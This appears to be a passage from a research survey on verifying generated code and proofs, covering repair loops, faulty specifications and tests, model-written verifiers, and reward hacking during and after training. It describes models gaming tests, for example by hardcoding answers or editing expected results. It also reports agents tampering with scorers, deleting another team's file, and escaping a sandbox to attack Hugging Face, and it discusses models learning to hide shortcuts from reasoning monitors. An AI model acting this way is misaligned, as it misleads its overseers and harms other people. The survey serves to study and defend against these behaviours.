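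Verma stopped both repair and fresh sampling at the first success and found that fresh sampling took less compute for all three models. When the smallest model was shown its failed program, adding the failing input and the correct result helped no more than saying only that the program was wrong. Both kinds of feedback did worse than starting over. Verma attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to make small changes to a failed program when a different approach is needed. Repair's disadvantage was smaller for stronger models, whose failed programs are presumably closer to correct. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* doesn't test any model larger than 7 billion parameters, so it can't show whether repair overtakes fresh sampling in stronger ones.

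*Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) separated the effect of the failed attempt from that of the error message. Qwen3.6-27B, with extended reasoning turned off, had four attempts at each of 167 hard theorems. It proved 45 when it started from scratch each time, but only 18 when the prompt included its previous failed proof. Adding the error message for that proof raised this to 40, while adding one from another problem raised it only to 26 or 27. The model was therefore using the content of the message, but mostly to offset the harm from seeing the failed proof.

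Much of that recovery came from 50 failed proofs written in the syntax of Lean 3, an obsolete version of the language. When the model received an error message showing that its syntax was wrong, the number of these theorems it proved rose from 8 to 25. When Li and Li replaced the model's own failed proof with one for a different theorem, the model proved 42 theorems, so a longer prompt wasn't the main problem. DeepSeek-Prover copied its own failed proof exactly in 61% of attempts, and error messages didn't help it.

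The 64-attempt results in the table come from only 11 problems per model, and for Qwen the difference between repair and fresh attempts could be due to chance. A repair prompt also contains earlier proofs and errors, so it averaged about 9,100 tokens, compared with 115 for a fresh prompt. When each method could use a total of 200,000 tokens, repair trailed fresh attempts by 26 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for DeepSeek-Prover. Even when Li and Li counted only the tokens the model generated, repair at best matched fresh attempts.

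They also cite the opposite result from Requena and co-authors, whose agent proved theorems more cheaply by refining its proofs than by starting again. That agent had access to leading models, library search and a managed record of past attempts. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) also cites systems for which iterative repair was substantially more efficient than independent sampling. The evidence against repair is therefore strongest for small and medium-sized models that receive their own raw failed attempts.

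A simple calculation shows when a repair is worth trying. Suppose a fresh attempt costs 1 and succeeds with probability $p$, while a repair costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $q$. Sampling until something passes costs $1/p$ on average. Trying one repair first, then sampling if it fails, costs $c + (1-q)/p$. The repair saves money only if

$$q > cp$$

If fresh attempts succeed 20% of the time and a repair takes twice as much compute, the repair has to succeed more than 40% of the time to be the better choice. Fixing an undefined variable might succeed that often, but correcting a misunderstood task probably won't. If fresh attempts succeed only 1% of the time, the threshold falls to 2%. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that fresh sampling requires enormous compute on problems the model rarely solves, so repair has the most potential there.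 But the repair success rate $q$ may also be very low on such problems, as Li and Li's results suggest.

Starting over is less attractive when an agent has spent a long time investigating a large program, because it has to repeat that work. *PAUSE* (2026) returned 223 failed coding runs to a point before the agent's first edit. The agent kept what it had learned about the program and received a new plan from GPT-5.6 Sol. It then solved 79 of the tasks, compared with 81 when it received the same plans but started over with a full budget. When Qwen3-30B-Thinking supplied the plans, resuming solved more tasks than restarting and used 41% fewer tokens. Keeping the investigation while dropping the failed edits may avoid much of the anchoring.

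*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) restarts the agent with no memory of the failed run, but lets it inspect the old edits and apply them if they look useful. The researchers had found that written summaries of the failed attempt led the next attempt into the same faulty reasoning.

Choosing when to give up is also difficult. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, reports that successful recoveries are usually much shorter than failed ones, and that further repairs rarely help once an agent has settled on a wrong diagnosis. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), restarting runs at the right step would have raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%. When GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and two older models chose the step, the expected rate fell by 3 to 8 percentage points. The models often restarted failing runs too late, and the newer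 ones also restarted many runs that would have succeeded.

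## What happens when checks are wrong or models are trained to pass them?

Resampling and repair push outputs towards whatever the verifier accepts, so a mistake in the verifier ends up in the results. Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it. This Java function meets the specification:

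```java
int[] sort(int[] nums) {
    return new int[0];
}
```

A specification for a function that sorts numbers might require the output to be in order without requiring it to contain the same numbers as the input. A function that always returns an empty list would satisfy this specification, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. More tests against the specification won't reveal the error, and Lean would accept a proof that the function satisfies it.

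A developer can also write a correct specification but a faulty check for it. Suppose the test program confirms that the output is in order, has the right length and contains the same set of values as the input. Sets ignore repeats, so for the input [2, 2, 1] the program would accept the incorrect output [1, 1, 2]. A check can also reject correct work. If the task is to sort customers by city, customers in the same city can appear in any order, and a test that compares the result with one stored answer will reject the other valid orders.

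Even with a complete specification and a correctly written test program, a model may find an output that passes without doing the task. If the only test inputs are [3, 1, 2] and [4], this function passes:

```java
int[] sort(int[] nums) {
    if (nums.length == 3) return new int[]{1, 2, 3};
    return nums;
}
```

A model that can change the test files could also edit the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, after the reward a model receives in training for passing a check. A hidden test with the list [9, 7, 8] would expose the function above, but not the one that returns an empty list, because a hidden test based on the same incomplete specification has the same gap.

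### Finding the missing requirement

"The same numbers" is harder to state than it seems. Requiring the right length rules out the empty list but allows [0, 0, 0]. Requiring every output number to come from the input still allows [1, 1, 1] for the input [3, 1, 2]. A complete requirement has to count how often each value $v$ appears:

$$\text{count}(v, \text{output}) = \text{count}(v, \text{input})$$

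A developer can find gaps like these by writing deliberately wrong programs and seeing whether the specification rejects them. The developer can also delete one clause of the specification at a time and look for a bad program that only the missing clause would have ruled out. In AlgoVeri, experts did this for some of the hardest tasks. Deleting clauses shows whether each one is needed, but it can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down, so someone still has to compare the specification with what its users want.

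Some evidence suggests that human review finds real faults. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes 8,993 model-written tasks, with model-written code that decides whether a response has cheated successfully. Human evaluators judged that 88% of the scenarios meant to allow cheating reliably worked as intended, but only 64% of those meant to rule it out. The figures don't measure how many faults the evaluators missed. Review is most practical when the specification is short compared with the work it covers, as with the 239 specifications in Anthropic's library project. The model also must not be able to change the specification after the review, which is why TopoVerus earned no reward for a proof that changed it.

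### Tests that pass wrong code

Weak tests let through a lot of wrong code. This happened with HumanEval's original tests in Iyengar's study, and with the command-line agents' own checks in the study by Luo and colleagues.

Established benchmarks have faulty checks too. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) screened 267 tasks from agent benchmarks and discarded 45 because of confirmed defects in the original materials. The discarded tasks included all 37 from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In 35 of these, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. In another, the agent had to remove scripts from a web page, and the check looked for an alert that a surviving script would trigger. If the browser failed to start, no alert appeared and the page passed. Three of the 50 SWE-bench tasks had errors in how the software read test reports. One of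 these errors gave full credit when a report contained no tests, so a patch that changed nothing could pass.

Developers can look for weak tests by mutating code, a method that DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward described in 1978. They make a small deliberate change to a correct program, such as having the sorting function drop its last element, and run the tests. If everything still passes, the tests cannot detect that fault. Yin and colleagues applied the idea to verifiers. They removed or weakened individual checks in 1,410 ways, and each change had to alter the verdict on at least one example solution. The examples for all 222 remaining tasks met this standard. But the researchers chose the changes by hand, and they don't list undetected mutations among their reasons for discarding tasks. The defects they found involved skipped tests, empty reports, browser failures, inconsistent verdicts and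 wrong answer keys.

Another approach is to look for ways to exploit a check before relying on it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, compiled eight recurring flaws from past incidents of reward hacking. They then built BenchJack, which has coding agents audit a benchmark for ways to score well without doing its tasks.

### When models write the checks

Developers increasingly need more checks than people can write, especially for training, so they have models write them. Yin and colleagues tested how well this works by giving each model a task's instructions and environment, but no reference solution, and asking it to write a program that accepts or rejects any proposed solution. They then ran these programs on 4,993 hidden examples. The correct examples included alternative solutions as well as the standard one. The wrong examples included attacks,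 which exploit gaps in a check, produce false signs of success, or interfere with the verification.

The table gives results for five of the 19 models, all in the same agent program.

| Model | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% |
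| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7% | 82.5% | 4.0% |

Every model's verifiers were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones. The gap was largest on tasks where the verifier had to judge the agent's interactions or their effects, such as whether a booking had been cancelled. On those tasks, the average model's verifiers accepted only 27.7% of correct solutions. A low attack rate can therefore be misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers accepted no attacks on those tasks, but they accepted only 23% of the correct solutions.

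Most of the false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task, right or wrong. In the detailed records for nine models, these verifiers produced 88% to 96% of false rejections. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, they were 68 to 75 of every 222 verifiers and produced about 94% of false rejections. This implies that the other verifiers wrongly rejected only a few percent of correct solutions.

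This makes false rejections more serious than they appear from the average. If a verifier accepts each correct output 67% of the time, resampling needs about 50% more tries. If it accepts every correct output on two thirds of tasks and nothing on the other third, resampling will never succeed on that third. A repair loop would do even worse there, because it would keep prompting the model to change correct work.

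Yin and colleagues read 16 of Astra's failed verifiers closely. One was for a shopping task involving three office items. It identified them using a keyword list that left out headphones, so it counted two items and rejected all nine correct solutions. Another, for a banking task, listed the tools an agent could use but omitted a harmless one that looks up past disputes.

Astra had tested these verifiers before submitting them. In eight of the 16 cases, its tests used only solutions that the faulty rule allowed. For example, every correct patch Astra tried for a Django bug changed the same file, so the tests never showed that the verifier would reject a valid fix in a different file. In the other eight, Astra submitted a verifier that had never accepted a complete solution, and said so in its final message. Yin and colleagues chose the 16 cases to explain known failures, so the even split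 doesn't show how common each problem is.

More reasoning didn't help much. Moving Astra from low to high effort raised its overall score by 0.5 points in one agent program and lowered it by 1.3 in another. At high effort, it more often used up its 20 permitted test runs, sometimes before it had written a verifier.

A developer can catch a verifier that rejects everything by requiring it to accept one known correct solution. To catch narrower mistakes, Yin and colleagues suggest changing something the task leaves open, such as which file a patch edits, and confirming that the verdict stays the same. They haven't tested how much this helps.

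### Judges that prefer their own work

An LLM judge may be too generous to outputs from the same model. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) uses summaries to study this self-preference, which it defines as a judge rating its own text above someone else's when people consider the two equally good. GPT-4 and Llama 2 recognized their own summaries more often than chance. When the researchers trained models to get better or worse at recognizing their own text, the strength of the preference changed too.

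For a verifier, self-preference means a higher false acceptance rate on its own model's outputs. This bias doesn't necessarily outweigh real differences in quality. GPT-5.2, for instance, accepted far more of the newer models' Lean translations than of its own. To measure the bias, a developer needs people to grade outputs from the verifier's own model and from another model, and can then compare the verifier's errors on the two sets.

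Using another company's model as the judge should reduce self-preference, but it may not catch many more mistakes, since judges from different developers share many of their errors, as Kohli's panel did. In the ExecCritic experiments, tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol helped a Qwen agent and tests written by a copy of the agent didn't, but Sol is a stronger model, so this doesn't show that independence made the difference. A different kind of verifier is more likely to make different mistakes. For example, running the sorting function on random lists will expose dropped numbers no matter how correct the code looks.

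### Training on whatever passes

Developers often use outputs that pass a check as training data. In fine-tuning on accepted samples, the model attempts many tasks and the developer trains it on the attempts that pass. This also trains the model to imitate any false acceptances, which make up a share of the data equal to one minus the precision of acceptance.

Repeatedly training a model on the outputs a verifier accepts can have effects that the verifier's average error rate doesn't predict. Suppose a model gets a task right 20% of the time, makes ordinary mistakes 79.9% of the time and uses a trick the other 0.1%. The verifier accepts 90% of the correct outputs, 2% of the ordinary mistakes and every use of the trick. Suppose also that after each round of training, the model produces the three kinds of output in the same proportions as they occurred among the accepted outputs.

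| Rounds of training | Correct | Trick | Ordinary mistakes | Pass the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 0.1% | 79.9% | 19.7% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 89.9% |
| 25 | 93.5% | 6.5% | under 0.1% | 90.7% |
| 51 | 48.1% | 51.9% | under 0.1% | 95.2% |

The share of correct outputs rises sharply in the first two rounds, then falls while the pass rate keeps rising, because the trick passes slightly more often than correct work. Each round multiplies the ratio of trick to correct outputs by $1/0.9$. A developer who measured the verifier before training would have found that it accepted only 2.1% of wrong outputs. Real training is less exact, but it also favours whatever passes most often.

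Reinforcement learning trains a model directly on the verifier's score. In a common version, the model writes several outputs for each task, and training makes those that scored above the group's average more likely. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested what happens when the score is wrong. A model had to give a decision and cite the features that determined it, and an exact verifier could score the whole explanation. The model scored 0.731 on held-out cases before training, and two runs averaged 0.871 after 150 steps with the exact verifier.

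The researchers also trained the model with a flawed verifier that rewarded it for citing features sufficient to settle the decision, even if some were unnecessary. The flawed verifier's score rose to 0.940, while the exact score fell to 0.667. In one late explanation, the model cited eight features when only three mattered. A longer list is more likely to be sufficient, so the model scored well by adding irrelevant features. The sorting specification had the same kind of gap, but here the model learned to exploit it during training.

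A third verifier checked only whether the decision was right. In 137 of the 150 steps, it gave every output in a group the same score, so the model had nothing to learn from. The exact score ended at 0.714, about where it started.

### Late passes in the training data

A pass that takes many attempts is more likely to be false, as with the earlier mixed batch of easy and hard tasks. Rao, Yu and colleagues measured this in mathematics in *Mining or Synthesis?* (February 2026). They grouped problems by how many samples it took to get both an accepted solution and a rejected one. Human experts and two language models then re-examined a random selection of the accepted solutions.

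| Share of accepted solutions judged wrong | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

On the hardest problems, nearly half of the accepted solutions were wrong. A developer auditing the data with Qwen2.5-72B would have estimated about an eighth. This gap is good evidence for having people check a sample of accepted outputs, particularly from tasks that needed many attempts.

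Rao and colleagues also explain the trend mathematically. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct solution and a fraction $f$ of wrong ones. If one in $N$ of all solutions to a problem passes, the share of wrong ones among those that pass is

$$\frac{f}{1-f}\,(N-1)$$

With $f = 0.05$, this is 5% for $N = 2$ and 37% for $N = 8$. The experts found a much less steep rise. One likely reason is that a problem whose first pass comes on the eighth attempt doesn't necessarily have a pass rate of one in eight, since the earlier failures may have been bad luck.

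The researchers then compared ways of building training data from these solutions. Each example paired an accepted solution with a rejected one, and training made the accepted one relatively more likely. For Llama 3.1 8B, taking up to 16 samples per problem produced 16,241 pairs, while taking two produced 5,246. The model averaged 20.7% on five mathematics benchmarks after training on the larger set, slightly below the 21.7% it averaged after training on the smaller one. Before this training, it scored 17.9%.

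False acceptances may not be the only cause. Rao and colleagues prove that learning a rare solution, even a correct one, requires a larger change to the model, and large changes can make training unstable. Their alternative, PACE, samples only two solutions. If both are wrong, the model receives the correct answer and revises one of its attempts. The system then removes the final answer from the revision and keeps the revision only if the model can reach the answer from the remaining reasoning. PACE scored 22.2% and processed each problem in about a fifth of the time needed for 16 samples. Its lead over plain two-sample training is within the reported margins of error, so most of the benefit may come from leaving out the late passes.

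### How often do agents cheat?

Models also cheat after training, when cheating no longer earns them reward. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the organisation's scoring code to get impossibly high scores. The models disavowed the strategy when asked and showed that they understood users wouldn't want it, so clearer instructions would not necessarily fix the problem. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses tasks that offer other natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, working out the answer from information stored near the task, and tampering with the functions that evaluate the result.

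The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for current models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
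|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes fooling a check, tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

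The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be chance, but small differences may be. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates also depend on the scenarios. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* tested earlier models in four scenarios and found that small changes to the prompt greatly affected the results. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

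A low rate in tests doesn't rule out serious incidents when many agents run at once. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Around 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

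Training on small cheats can also lead to larger ones. In the experiments with the 8,993 model-written tasks, fine-tuning a model to cheat where the harm was minor greatly increased successful cheating where the harm was serious. A cheat that a check wrongly accepts into the training data can therefore increase cheating on other tasks, including more harmful ones.

### Penalizing what the model writes

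Reasoning models often discuss a shortcut before taking it. Penalizing a model for this discussion may teach it to stop mentioning shortcuts rather than to stop taking them, which would make its reasoning less useful to anyone monitoring it.

Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, describes monitoring written reasoning as one of the company's most effective techniques. To preserve it, the company avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. But avoiding penalties on the reasoning may not be enough. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) notes that the patterns models develop to score well with a reward model also appear in their reasoning, even though most reward models score only the final response.

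Developers can instead train a model to admit what influenced it. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first taught models to acknowledge hints such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". They then used reinforcement learning on tasks where hints pointed to wrong answers that would earn a high reward. The prepared models exploited a hint without mentioning it in 6% of responses, compared with 88% for models without the preparation. The method makes cheating visible but doesn't prevent it. By the end of training, the prepared models admitted the hints' influence 94% of the time.

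### Checks that the model hasn't seen

Hidden tests are the usual remedy for code that hardcodes the answers to visible tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests with other ways of detecting cheating by giving agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily hardcode the answers or edit the test files. An LLM judge was highly effective at identifying clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

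Failing hidden tests is weak evidence of cheating, because an honest program with a bug fails them too. But someone deciding whether to use the sorting function only needs to know whether it's wrong, and hidden tests are well suited to finding that out as long as they cover inputs that the visible tests miss.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts whose use software can detect. In the sorting task, a developer could leave a file of expected answers in the agent's folder and record whether the agent opens it. This is meant to identify cheating reliably without people or LLM judges, but it detects only the use of planted shortcuts.

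Adding a rule for each trick has a similar limit. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a model looks for suspicious patterns during training and adds a penalty for each. In a clinical counselling task, the average number of these patterns per reply nearly tripled when the reward model alone guided training. With the penalties, some patterns became much rarer, but each kept becoming more common as before until a penalty explicitly covered it. Other patterns persisted despite their penalties, so the list of penalties tended to get longer.

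A hidden test also loses its value if the system starts optimizing against it. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that this can happen without any training, when developers select among outputs or repeatedly edit a prompt. If a developer keeps generating sorting functions until one passes the hidden tests, those tests have been used to select the function, and the developer needs a fresh set to estimate independently how often accepted functions are wrong.
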